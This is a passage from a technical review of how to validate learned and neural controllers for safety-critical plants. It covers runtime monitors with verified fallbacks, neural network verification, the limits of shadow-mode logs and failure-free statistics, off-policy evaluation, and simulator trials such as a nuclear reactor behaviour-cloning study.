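Some filters use a control barrier function to slow the approach to the edge of the safe region. The function is negative in every unsafe state, and the filter limits how quickly it may fall inside the safe region. For the small plant, the function could be the remaining margin, 5 - |x|, and the filter could let it fall by at most half in one cycle. At x = 4 the margin is 1, so the next error may be no larger than 4.5, and the largest permitted command drops from 0.6 to 0.1.

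In complex plants, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem every cycle to find the smallest change. Jäger and colleagues object that an answer before the deadline is hard to guarantee, and that the problem may have no solution when the actuator's limits conflict with the safety rule. Filters can also chatter near the edge of the safe region, where small changes in the state turn the rule on and off. A third option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. This makes control smoother but is hard to prove safe, partly because the commands can cancel out. In the small plant, an equal blend of +1 and -1 is 0, which would let the error keep growing.

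A filter can also check a candidate's commands in shadow mode and record which ones it would have rejected. A low count can be misleading because it may reflect the live controller's performance rather than the candidate's. The small plant's filter accepts every possible command when the error is below 3.64. If the live controller kept the error under 1.67 throughout the trial, the log would contain no rejections even if the candidate proposed the worst command at every cycle.

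### Overcautious monitors

An underestimate of the recoverable set is safe but can make the candidate useless. If engineers certified only |x| ≤ 1.67 for the small plant, the monitor would have to take over at 0.61 instead of 3.64. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* therefore sets two goals for the monitor, to keep the system safe and to use the complex controller as much as possible.

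Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, pursued that aim for neural controllers, and researchers have continued to work on it. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot two fallbacks, a slow one that could recover from a wide range of states and a fast one that could recover from a narrower range. The monitor could leave the candidate in command as long as either fallback could recover. In simulation, the robot was on average 0.44 metres from its path when a fallback took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when each fallback worked alone. The candidate gained only a little freedom, but the robot recovered faster than with the slow fallback alone.

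A larger gain came from letting the safety system use some of the neural network's output, which designers of such systems normally forbid. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) applies this idea to self-driving cars. In the group's earlier design, a simple verified detector used laser measurements to look for obstacles and stopped the car if the neural network had missed one. The detector had no lane information, so it also braked for objects parked in the next lane. The new version takes the lane boundaries from the network and only eases off the throttle for an obstacle in a neighbouring lane.

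Each design had ten runs in a driving simulator, with a fault that hid the obstacle from the network. With the obstacle in the next lane, the earlier design finished the route once and the new one seven times, and neither hit anything. The unprotected network finished all ten runs, and faster. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected network crashed every time, while both protected designs stopped before the obstacle.

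In the new architecture, the safety system can also send the car's planner the limit that its proposed action would break and request another action before overriding it. Bansal and colleagues tested this feature in a different simulator, where the car got past the obstacle and finished 29 of 39 runs.

Using the network's output adds a way for faults to spread. The proof requires the function that supplies this output to be independent of the one that the safety system guards. This rules out, for example, a shared preprocessing stage, where one fault could cause errors in both the network and its guard. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, the new design is as likely to fail as the earlier one, or more likely. In the experiments, one network produced both outputs. The paper treats them as independent because neither depends on the other, but a fault in anything they share, such as the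 camera images, could affect both. The same problem would arise in a plant whose monitor relied on a learned estimate of a temperature that no sensor measures.

### Verifying the network itself

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a required property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range. If the property fails for some input, the verifier can return that input as a counterexample. Many verifiers handle networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which neurons receive positive inputs reduces the network to a linear formula.

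Two such neurons are enough to reproduce the small plant's live controller, including its saturation. If R(z) stands for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the network is

u = 1 - R(0.6x + 1) + R(0.6x - 1)

The neurons switch on at x = -1.67 and x = 1.67, which divides the range from -5 to 5 into three pieces. Within each piece the next state is a straight line in x, so its largest and smallest values lie at the ends:

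| Present error | Next error |
|---|---|
| -5 to -1.67 | -4.5 to -0.83 |
| -1.67 to 1.67 | -0.83 to 0.83 |
| 1.67 to 5 | 0.83 to 4.5 |

If the error is within 5, the next error is within 4.5. Checking four points proves this for infinitely many states. The same argument applies at each cycle, so the plant never passes its limit.

The number of pieces makes this difficult. A network with n neurons of this kind has up to 2^n patterns of on and off, which is 65,536 for 16 neurons, more than 4 billion for 32, and a 39-digit number for 128. Many patterns never occur, and good verifiers avoid checking most of the rest, but the work can still grow very fast as neurons are added.

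Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, measured that growth on a simulated satellite that approaches another one. Six numbers described its relative position and speed. The networks they verified were barrier functions and did not issue commands. If such a function meets its conditions everywhere, it proves that the satellite stays in the safe region under the given controller. They used SEEV, a recent verifier designed for this kind of network:

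| Network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Proved safe | 50 seconds |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Proved safe | 253 seconds |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer | Over 2 hours |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Found unsafe | 6 seconds |

The largest network took the least time to check because a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim. The network on which SEEV timed out was also faulty, as Henzinger and colleagues found by other means, so a plant owner shouldn't treat a timeout as a pass.

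A runtime monitor revealed the fault by checking only the part of the state space that the satellite could reach soon. It found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead, and in 164 when it looked 200 steps, or 20 seconds, ahead. The check took less than 16 milliseconds a step on average, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. However, the guarantee holds only if every check finishes within one interval. According to the paper, the check can also need more computation near the edge of the certified region, where a late answer would do the most harm.

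Some controllers are small enough for direct verification to be worth trying, such as the network that balanced the pendulum in the previous section. Bansal and colleagues consider existing methods too computationally demanding for the large networks in self-driving cars. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and some robots. It recommends keeping them away from direct control and verifying the simpler components around them.

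Zheng and colleagues also point out that it is difficult to state what to prove. A verifier might show that small changes in a network's input cause only small changes in its output, but this does not establish that a reactor stays below its temperature limit. A proof of that has to cover the reactor's behavior as well as the network's.

### Whether the candidate still needs validation

If the monitor and fallback are proved to work, even an arbitrarily bad candidate cannot break the safety limits. This is useful when the candidate is a network too large for any verifier to handle. But the proof covers only those limits. In the small plant, a candidate that held the error at 3 forever would be useless, yet it would never trigger the monitor. The owner would still have to validate the candidate's performance, including how often it causes the fallback to take over.

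The safety claim has conditions of its own. Sha lists three for the software: faults in the candidate must not corrupt the monitor or fallback, both must run on time, and the fallback must work correctly despite the faults that the design is meant to tolerate. The argument also needs a correct model of the plant, working sensors, and a starting point inside the recoverable set. The small plant's threshold is sensitive to several of these:

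| Condition | Largest measured error at which the candidate may keep command |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3.64 |
| Disturbance of up to 0.2 per cycle | 3.45 |
| Sensor may read up to 0.5 too low | 3.14 |
| Switch takes effect one cycle late | 2.40 |
| Switch takes effect two cycles late | 1.27 |
| Uncorrected error grows by a factor of 1.3, not 1.1 | 1.79 |

A late switch is dangerous because the candidate can send several bad commands in a row. With a delay of one cycle, the condition becomes 1.1(1.1|x| + 1) + 1 ≤ 5. With a delay of four cycles, a candidate could push the plant from zero error past 5 before the fallback acted, so no threshold would be safe. Such delays are realistic. Sha and colleagues proved that a three-computer version of Simplex would take at most twice the longest sampling period to replace a misbehaving controller once the violation became detectable. Jäger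 and colleagues timed their monitor over 81,749 decisions. It took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, well within the robot's 50-millisecond cycle, but they still call for a formal timing analysis.

A faulty sensor can make both the monitor and the fallback fail. If the small plant's sensor reads 3.6 when the true error is 4.1, the monitor leaves the candidate in command, and one bad command takes the error to 5.51. Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails and that every obstacle stands still. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the plant's state can be worked out from its measurements, which is often untrue of a chemical process with few sensors.

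The most fragile condition may be that the model of the plant is accurate. Suppose that wear has raised the small plant's growth factor to 1.3 and nobody has updated the monitor. At an error of 3.6 the monitor still does not act, but it is already too late. Even if the fallback took over at once, the error would rise to 3.68, then 3.78, and pass 5 on the seventh cycle. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, makes the same point about physical failures, which change how the system behaves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. The paper proposes an extended architecture to handle software and physical failures together.

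Jäger and colleagues' robot shows how much a modest error in the model can matter. Their monitor predicted where the robot would be if the candidate's current command continued, and switched to the fallback controller if that point lay outside the recoverable set. According to the proof, looking one control cycle ahead was enough. They tested this by reversing the candidate's steering for three seconds in simulations that used the same equations as the proof. Across 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path, within the 1-metre limit.

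The next tests used a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise. Looking one cycle ahead now let the robot stray by up to 3.3 metres, and it still exceeded the limit with a look-ahead of five cycles. On the physical robot, the one-cycle monitor allowed a deviation of 11.4 metres. Ten cycles were enough with either fallback alone, but the robot exceeded the limit three times when it could switch between the two. Only a look-ahead of 15 cycles, or 0.75 seconds, kept it within the limit in every test.

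For the final trial, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot around an outdoor track, with the look-ahead set to 12 cycles. Excluding the start and end of the track, the fallbacks took over three times in three runs, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The look-ahead that made this possible came from the earlier trials, not the proof, so the physical robot's safety depended partly on test results. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip and actuator delay to the equations so that a future proof could supply the margin.

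## Statistics: what shadow logs and failure-free hours can show

When a proof depends on an imperfect model of the plant, the case for promoting the candidate model must rest partly on data. A shadow trial provides a log of the candidate's proposals and a count of failure-free hours. Every entry in the log records a state that the live controller produced, even though a loop that cycles once a second adds more than 31 million entries a year.

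### The missing counterfactual

Statisticians use the term counterfactual for what a shadow log leaves out, the states to which the candidate's own commands would have led.

Suppose the small plant's candidate is u = -0.05x, which pushes in the right direction but too weakly. During the shadow trial, the live controller, u = -0.6x, keeps the error within 0.1 of zero. The two outputs differ by 0.55|x|, so they are never more than 0.055 apart, which is less than 3 per cent of the actuator's range. In command, however, the candidate gives

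x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) - 0.05 x(t) = 1.05 x(t)

and the error grows by 5 per cent a cycle. Starting from 0.1, it passes the safety limit of 5 after 81 cycles.

A stricter tolerance would not solve the problem. In every state, the rule u = -1.15x disagrees with the live controller by exactly as much as the weak candidate does, yet it removes 95 per cent of the error each cycle. Predicting one step ahead helps little. From an error of 0.1, the weak candidate would move the plant to 0.105 and the live controller would move it to 0.05. Both are far from 5, because the harm comes from repeating a slightly bad command.

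Shadow logs are better evidence for models that only predict or raise alarms than for controllers, because analysts can often compare a prediction or alarm with what happened next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a limit to this comparison for a safety monitor in a self-driving car. If the monitor lets the car continue, later sensor readings can show whether that was right. If the monitor brakes, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. The reconstruction depends on a model and may be inconclusive. Analysts need the same kind of reconstruction whenever a shadow controller's command differs from the live command.

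### Estimating the plant's response from the log

A better analysis of the same log would estimate how the plant responds to commands, and then calculate what the candidate would do to it. Engineers call the first step system identification. For the small plant, they might assume that

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t)

and try to find a and b. Under the candidate, each cycle multiplies the error by a - 0.05b. If that factor is above 1, the loop is unstable.

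A log of ordinary running can't separate the two numbers. The live controller always sends -0.6x, so the log reveals only that the error halves, or that a - 0.6b = 0.5. Many pairs fit:

| a | b | Factor under the live controller | Factor under the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.775 |

The candidate is dangerous only if the first row is correct, and a million more entries of the same kind would not show which row is correct. Random disturbances don't help either, because the command stays in fixed proportion to the error.

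The log has to include times when that proportion changed. In a plant without noise, one large excursion would be enough. At x = 5 the actuator saturates at -1 and the next error is 4.5, which fits only a = 1.1 and b = 1. A period under manual control or with a different gain would also work. Otherwise, engineers can add a small random test signal to the live commands. Suppose the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the signal randomly adds or subtracts 0.01. About 2,900 cycles would then put the candidate's estimated factor two standard errors above 1. Doubling the signal to 0.02 would reduce that to about 1,100 cycles. The plant owner has to agree to the signal because it slightly disturbs the process, so the trial is no longer purely observational.

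Real plants have more variables and delays, and their data must vary in enough independent ways to separate all the unknown coefficients, a property control engineers call persistent excitation. Well-run plants tend to produce little such data, because good control keeps variables near their set points. A precise estimate from data within 0.1 of the set point may still be wrong at a distance of 3, where a real process can respond differently.

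### Compounding error

Some learned controllers are trained to copy an operator or an existing controller, a method called behaviour cloning. For these models, close agreement in shadow mode mostly repeats the test they passed in training. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell published the standard analysis of how such a model's mistakes accumulate. Their bound uses the probability ε that the model chooses a different action from the expert it copies at each step, the number of steps H, and a maximum cost of 1 per step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound on the model's extra cost as roughly the smaller of H and εH².

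The square appears because one mistake can take the system to states that the expert never visited, which the copy was not trained on. If the copy never recovers, every step after its first mistake is also bad. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, a copy that recovers at once averages 0.1 bad steps, while one that never recovers averages 48. Over 2,000 steps the averages are 0.2 and 187, so without recovery, doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the average number of bad steps.

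The same paper proves that no learning method can avoid this growth in every case without further assumptions, even if it can consult the expert as it explores. One helpful assumption is that the learner knows how the system responds to actions, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). This is another reason to identify the plant as well as compare outputs.

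Ross and Bagnell's analysis counts separate mistakes, but a valve position is continuous, and a copy will almost always get it slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs systems in which such an error can grow exponentially, by about 6 per cent a step, until it reaches a ceiling. With the small plant's weak candidate, the error grows in much the same way, by 5 per cent a step. These are worst cases, and a candidate that corrects its own errors, such as u = -1.15x, avoids them. Experiments in simulators have also found accurate copies that control badly, and the shadow log alone may not show whether a team's candidate is one of them.

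### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation is the reinforcement-learning term for judging one controller from another's data. The oldest family of methods gives each logged action an importance weight, which is the candidate's probability of choosing that action divided by the live controller's. For a run of many cycles, analysts multiply the weights.

Suppose the small plant's live controller chose at random between -0.6x and -0.05x, picking -0.05x one time in ten. The candidate always picks -0.05x, so a cycle in which the live controller also picked it gets a weight of 10, and any other cycle gets zero. These weights give a workable estimate for a single cycle. But it takes 81 cycles to reach the limit, and only one run in 10^81 would match the candidate in all of them and have a weight above zero.

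The variance of the weights also grows when the two controllers are similar, but more slowly. If the live controller chooses between two actions with equal probability and the candidate chooses them 60 and 40 per cent of the time, the weights for 81 cycles have an average of 1 and a variance of about 23. For 1,000 cycles the variance is about 10^17, and a few runs dominate any estimate. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) is named after this problem.

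Most industrial controllers make no random choices. The small plant's real live controller sends -0.05x only when the error is exactly zero, so for any other error, calculating the weight would require division by zero, however long the log is.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* proposes weighting single steps, rather than whole runs, by how often each controller would visit a given state and take a given action. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) gives the conditions under which long-run evaluation can succeed. If the system's rules change over time, the two controllers have to be similar. If the rules stay fixed and the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next, one long record can be enough even for dissimilar controllers. This second result does not apply to a plant that drifts or has too few sensors to record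 the full state. The log must also cover the states that the candidate would visit. The small plant's log does not, because it contains no errors from 0.1 to 5, which the weak candidate would pass through.

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a value function, which predicts the long-run reward from each state. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) shows that its method greatly reduces bias if either the weights or the value function is accurate. A deterministic live controller provides no usable weights, so the estimate depends entirely on the value function.

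The remaining option is a model-based estimate, in which analysts fit a model of the plant and simulate the candidate on it. The calculation with a and b was a simple example. Small errors in the fit can greatly change the prediction. If the estimated growth factor were 1.04 instead of 1.05, the predicted error after 81 cycles would be 2.4 instead of 5.2, and the candidate would appear to stay within the limit. If the estimate were 0.99, the predicted error would shrink toward zero. A useful analysis therefore includes the whole range of growth factors that fit the log, and the candidate remains unproven if any of them is above 1.

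### Zero failures in T hours

Data collected while the candidate is in control avoid the counterfactual problem, because they record the results of its own actions. But dangerous failures should be rare, so a trial will probably contain none. A failure-free record still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, though it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

Let λ be the number of failures per hour, and assume that it is constant and that failures occur independently. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(-λT). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

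e^(-λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one failure does occur, the 95 per cent bound rises to about 4.7/T.

| Failure-free operation | Upper bound on failures per hour, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 840 hours (5 weeks), the length of one chemical-plant run under a learned controller | 0.0036 |
| 4 years without a pause | 0.000085 |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | 0.00001 |
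| 3 million hours (342 years) | 0.000001 |

After 840 hours without a failure, the data are still compatible with a dangerous failure every 280 hours, or about every 12 days. The four-year figure is a best case, since any shutdown or software change would reduce the hours that count.

The third row matters because IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, sets 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour as the upper limit for safety integrity level 1, the least strict, in continuous operation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's table, which requires 3 million hours for this level at 95 per cent confidence because that figure is based on the stricter end of the level's range. The same row gives only 460,000 hours for 99 per cent confidence. Greater confidence in the same target takes more hours, so the two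 figures must refer to different targets, and the smaller one fits the looser limit of 0.00001.

Engineers count demands instead of hours for equipment that acts only when called on, such as a fallback controller. The table's figure for level 1 is 300 demands without a failure, at 95 per cent confidence. A fallback that took over once a month would need 25 years to reach that number.

### When the hours count

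The bound depends on its assumptions. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on software evaluation, lists the conditions for treating software as "proven in use". The version must not change, the inputs and conditions must match those of the intended use, and the assessor must have detected every failure. According to the chapter, even a small departure from these conditions can greatly reduce confidence, because software can behave very differently after a slight change in its inputs.

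Daniels and Tudor object to the method itself, arguing that a program's chance of failure is seldom the same on every run. In one of their examples, a program that can't handle 29 February starts on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and the next day it fails. The formula would have given it almost the same bound as the four-year record in the table. They also deny that a million copies each running for an hour are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. The short runs could not reveal a counter that overflows after a week or an integral term that builds up slowly.

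Software always fails in the same way when exactly the same circumstances recur, but defenders of the statistics argue that the timing of failures can still be treated as random because nobody knows when those circumstances will arise. That is reasonable when failures depend on a varied stream of inputs, but not when a fault is tied to a date or to the age of a catalyst. A sensible trial would cover start-ups, shutdowns, changes of feedstock and at least one full maintenance cycle, however long that takes.

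Successive control cycles are related, since each state follows from the last. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to include doubt about independence in the calculation and still obtain a cautious bound.

Shadow hours do not meet the condition about matching use. They can support a claim about how often the candidate crashes, answers late or produces an impossible value. But the small plant's weak candidate could run in shadow for 34 years without any sign of danger, and entering those years in the formula would give 0.00001 failures per hour, a figure unrelated to the risk.

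Recording only the total number of failures, without their types, can make an assessor more optimistic about a system. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who knew whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed danger with assessors who knew only the total. In their example, one failure occurs after a long clean record. An assessor who knew only the total could regain 95 per cent confidence after enough further failure-free decisions. An assessor who had the same initial beliefs about the total failure rate but knew the failure's type could never regain it. This assessor's initial beliefs allowed for a good system in which that type of failure was almost impossible, so seeing one was strong evidence against the system being good. The assessor could regain confidence if there was also evidence that neither type could be arbitrarily rare.

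### How far testing alone can go

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this kind of evidence. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testing one copy until its first failure would take more than 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

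Reliability growth models predict a program's future failure rate from how much it has improved as engineers found and fixed bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause failures most often appear first, so later ones take longer to find.

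A team can shorten the testing of a slow system by simulating it faster than real time. At 1,000 times the plant's speed, a simulator could complete the 300,000 hours for level 1 in 12.5 days. But the resulting bound would apply to the simulated plant, and the team would need separate evidence that the real plant fails in the same ways.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with data. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they derived the probability that a system with T clean hours behind it will run for another t hours without failing:

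T / (T + t)

There is therefore an even chance of another T hours without failure. After 840 failure-free hours, this observer could be 95 per cent sure of only the next 44. To be confident of much longer failure-free operation, an observer has to start with strong beliefs, which Littlewood and Strigini insist need a scientific basis. They also warn that nobody can put a limit on how much harm a bad fix might do. The same caution applies to retraining a model.

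Both papers mainly addressed targets such as one failure in a billion hours. The limit for level 1 is 10,000 times looser. Ten identical units could in principle collect the 300,000 hours in 3.4 years, if their conditions were similar enough to pool the records. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) takes the middle position that engineers can usefully measure software reliability in some cases but probably not in all.

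### Using evidence from before the trial

There is usually some evidence about a controller before it goes live, such as proofs, simulator tests and the record of similar systems. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the assessor must use this evidence to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian methods need only one or two statements, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the rate is below this value". Confidence is then calculated from the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with those statements.

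*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives an example from self-driving cars. With no prior evidence, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than the average US driver. If an assessor is already 90 per cent sure that the car is 100 times safer than this target, 69 million miles are enough. The same calculation for level 1 reduces the requirement from 300,000 hours to about 75,000, or 8.6 years. If the initial confidence is 80 per cent, the requirement is 157,000 hours, and at 50 per cent there is almost no reduction.

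Bishop and colleagues suggest a more modest goal. Instead of bounding the failure rate for all time, a plant owner can ask how much further operation the record supports. They calculate this from the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. Applied to 840 clean hours, their results are:

| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation with a 95% chance of no failure |
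|---|---|
| 7% | 34 hours |
| 50% | 168 hours |
| 82% | 840 hours |
| 92% | 4,200 hours |
| 95% | 84,000 hours |

In the last row, the assessor was already 95 per cent confident before the trial, so the 840 hours added almost nothing. The middle rows are more useful because they justify a limited extension, and if that also goes well, the longer record justifies the next one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the early service of a new airliner this way. Flight tests could support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet, and those months could support the next six with a larger one.

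Installing the controller on more units uses up the allowance faster. If an owner with 4,200 hours in hand installs it on five units, the allowance lasts five weeks. Bishop and colleagues think the method fits vehicles doing limited tasks in protected places, such as a mine, but they do not expect anyone to have much prior confidence that a consumer self-driving car is free of dangerous faults. A neural network that controls a reactor also has a limited task, but unless the network is small enough to verify, it would be hard to argue that it has no dangerous fault. An assessor could instead claim that its failure rate is very low, but the table is then a fair approximation only for short periods.

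The prior matters so much because a small doubt can dominate the risk. Strigini (2025) imagined that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident no more than once in 10 million flights, while the other 10 per cent have one in every 100. A passenger on a new model would face an accident risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad tenth. After 1,000 safe flights, the risk would fall to about one in 7 million, because a model that bad would almost certainly have had an accident by then. If the bad tenth instead had an accident once in 1,000 flights, the same record would reduce the risk only from one in 10,000 to one in 25,000. Early hours in command therefore expose terrible controllers much more reliably than mediocre ones. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, argue that risk assessments should include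 such doubt explicitly, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where the original assessment was badly wrong.

### Borrowing the live controller's record

Plant owners who credit a candidate model with the live controller's long safe history can be too optimistic, even when the new model is certain to be at least as good. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) reported this finding in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

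If an assessor thinks an old system is equally likely to fail once in 100 demands or once in 10,000, and the same two possibilities apply to the new system, 1,000 successful tests of the new system would practically rule out the worse rate. The expected failure rate would then be about one in 10,000. If the improvement instead changes the worse rate to one in 1,000 and leaves the better one alone, the new system is never worse than the old one, but the expected rate after the same tests is 3.6 times as high as in the first case. Tests are less likely to reveal a rarer fault, so passing them is weaker evidence that the fault is absent.

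*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much an unchanged controller's record counts when it moves to new conditions. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and now has to drive in summer. With an assumed 90 per cent confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of further winter driving levelled off. The method does not yet cover changes to the system itself, so it can't justify counting a model's record from before it was retrained. It also can't justify counting shadow hours as hours in control, because it needs grounds for believing that the new conditions are no worse, and a candidate that takes command may create worse ones.

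Another approach is to require less reliability from the candidate. The textbook chapter describes an argument by Littlewood and Rushby for systems with two channels, a complex one that does the work and a very simple one that can bring the system to a safe state. The complex channel might fail on one demand in 1,000, which about 3,000 realistic failure-free tests could support. Engineers might also put the chance that the simple channel contains any fault at one in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. The assessor then adds the chance of a shared fault that defeats both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, which the chapter sets at one in 100,000. The total is 1.1 in 100,000, far lower than the figure for either channel alone.

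A candidate with a verified monitor and fallback has roughly this form if the plant can reach a safe state and the monitor reliably detects when the candidate is failing. More than 90% of the total comes from shared faults, so improving the candidate would barely change it. Giving the monitor its own sensors could remove one source of shared failure.

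## Experiments in simulators: accuracy against safe control

A simulator can show the states that a candidate model's own commands lead to, which are missing from a shadow log. Researchers can train a model until it agrees closely with an expert controller, give it control of a simulated plant, and count how often the plant exceeds its limits. In such experiments, researchers have found that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how safely they control the plant.

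### A network that imitates a reactor controller

Electricity grids increasingly need nuclear plants to raise and lower their output with demand, although most plants were built to run at constant power. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) studied a learned controller for this task on a simulated pressurised water reactor. Two of the three work for the reactor company Framatome.

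Their expert is a model predictive controller. To keep the power balanced between the upper and lower halves of the core, it injects boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the cooling water or dilutes the boron already there. Each plan covers the next 30 minutes and consists of three ten-minute commands. The balance is measured by the axial offset, which is the difference between the two halves' power divided by the total. It must stay within 5 percentage points of a reference value.

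The researchers ran the expert through 260 simulated 48-hour periods, producing about 80,000 examples of what it does in a given state. They trained four neural networks to copy it, then added 100 more periods for each network using DAgger, a method in which the network is in control and the expert supplies the right command for every state the network reaches. This should make errors compound less, since the network also learns from states that its own mistakes produce.

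Each network then controlled the reactor alone for 1,000 new 48-hour periods. In a second test, the network only suggested a starting point for the expert's optimiser, which then calculated the command. Two networks encoded all the inputs together, while the other two used separate encodings for slow variables such as xenon, fast variables such as power, and the demand forecast.

| Network | Average gap from the expert's commands | Runs within the limit, network alone | Runs within the limit, network plus optimiser |
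|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs encoded together | 0.80% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Same, but twice as wide | 0.98% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Inputs encoded separately | 0.78% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Same, trained to avoid overlap within each code | 0.68% | 95.3% | 100% |

The first and third networks were almost equally accurate, yet one broke the limit in 59 runs and the other in 22. The most accurate network broke it in 47. The least accurate network had the most failures, so accuracy was of some use as a guide, but an engineer who relied on it would have chosen the wrong network.

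In one failure, demand rose for some time, then suddenly reversed about 15 hours into the run. The network did not react well enough, and the axial offset fell below -5 per cent. Beja-Battais and colleagues report that most violations were small but don't give the sizes. They treat any violation as a failure because the reactor has to stay within its permitted range.

Even the safest network performed poorly by the standards of functional safety, with 22 bad runs in 48,000 simulated hours, or about one every three months. If each were a dangerous failure, the rate would be 46 times the limit for safety integrity level 1. Even 48,000 hours with no failures would not show that the network meets the limit, because the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would still be six times too high.

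Giving the optimiser a starting point removed nearly all the failures and cut computing time by about 15 per cent. The saving was larger when demand changed abruptly, because the optimiser's usual starting point, its own previous plan, was then out of date. The widest network still had four bad runs. The paper does not explain them, but the optimiser stopped after at most 30 attempts to improve its answer, so with a bad starting point it may sometimes have stopped before reaching a safe answer.

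Letting the network act alone saved far more time. A 48-hour run took about 20 seconds instead of 348, and most of that time went to simulating the reactor. But the expert already ran about 500 times faster than real time on a server processor. A plant with similar hardware would gain little from the extra speed and lose the optimiser's check on every command.

Close imitation can be enough for safe control if engineers bound the largest gap between the two controllers' commands instead of measuring the average. In the small plant described earlier, the live controller never lets an error within the safety limit of 5 grow beyond 4.5 on the next cycle. A candidate whose command is always within 0.5 of the live controller's therefore can't push the plant past 5. The weak candidate in the statistics section was within 0.055 of the live controller in its shadow trial, but at an error of 5 the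 gap is 0.75, more than the 0.5 allowed. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies this idea to a simulated chemical reactor. The expert controller that the network imitates leaves a margin for disturbances, and a certified bound keeps the network's error within that margin. Neither controller broke a limit in simulation, even when starting near the edge of the safe region, and the network was about 35 times as fast as the expert.

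### Using a simulator to approve or reject controllers

*DEPLOY-RL* uses simulator tests to decide whether to promote a controller trained by reinforcement learning. It first searches for conditions, such as sensor noise, delays and drift, under which the controller fails. It scores each simulation on how often the controller broke limits, how bad its worst results were and how long it took to recover. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

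The search fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next test, because random testing would waste many simulations on conditions that are obviously safe or unsafe. It prioritises conditions that have a predicted score close to 0.8, have an uncertain prediction, and are likely to occur when the plant is in service. It needed about 152 simulations per controller, compared with 185 for the most efficient alternative.

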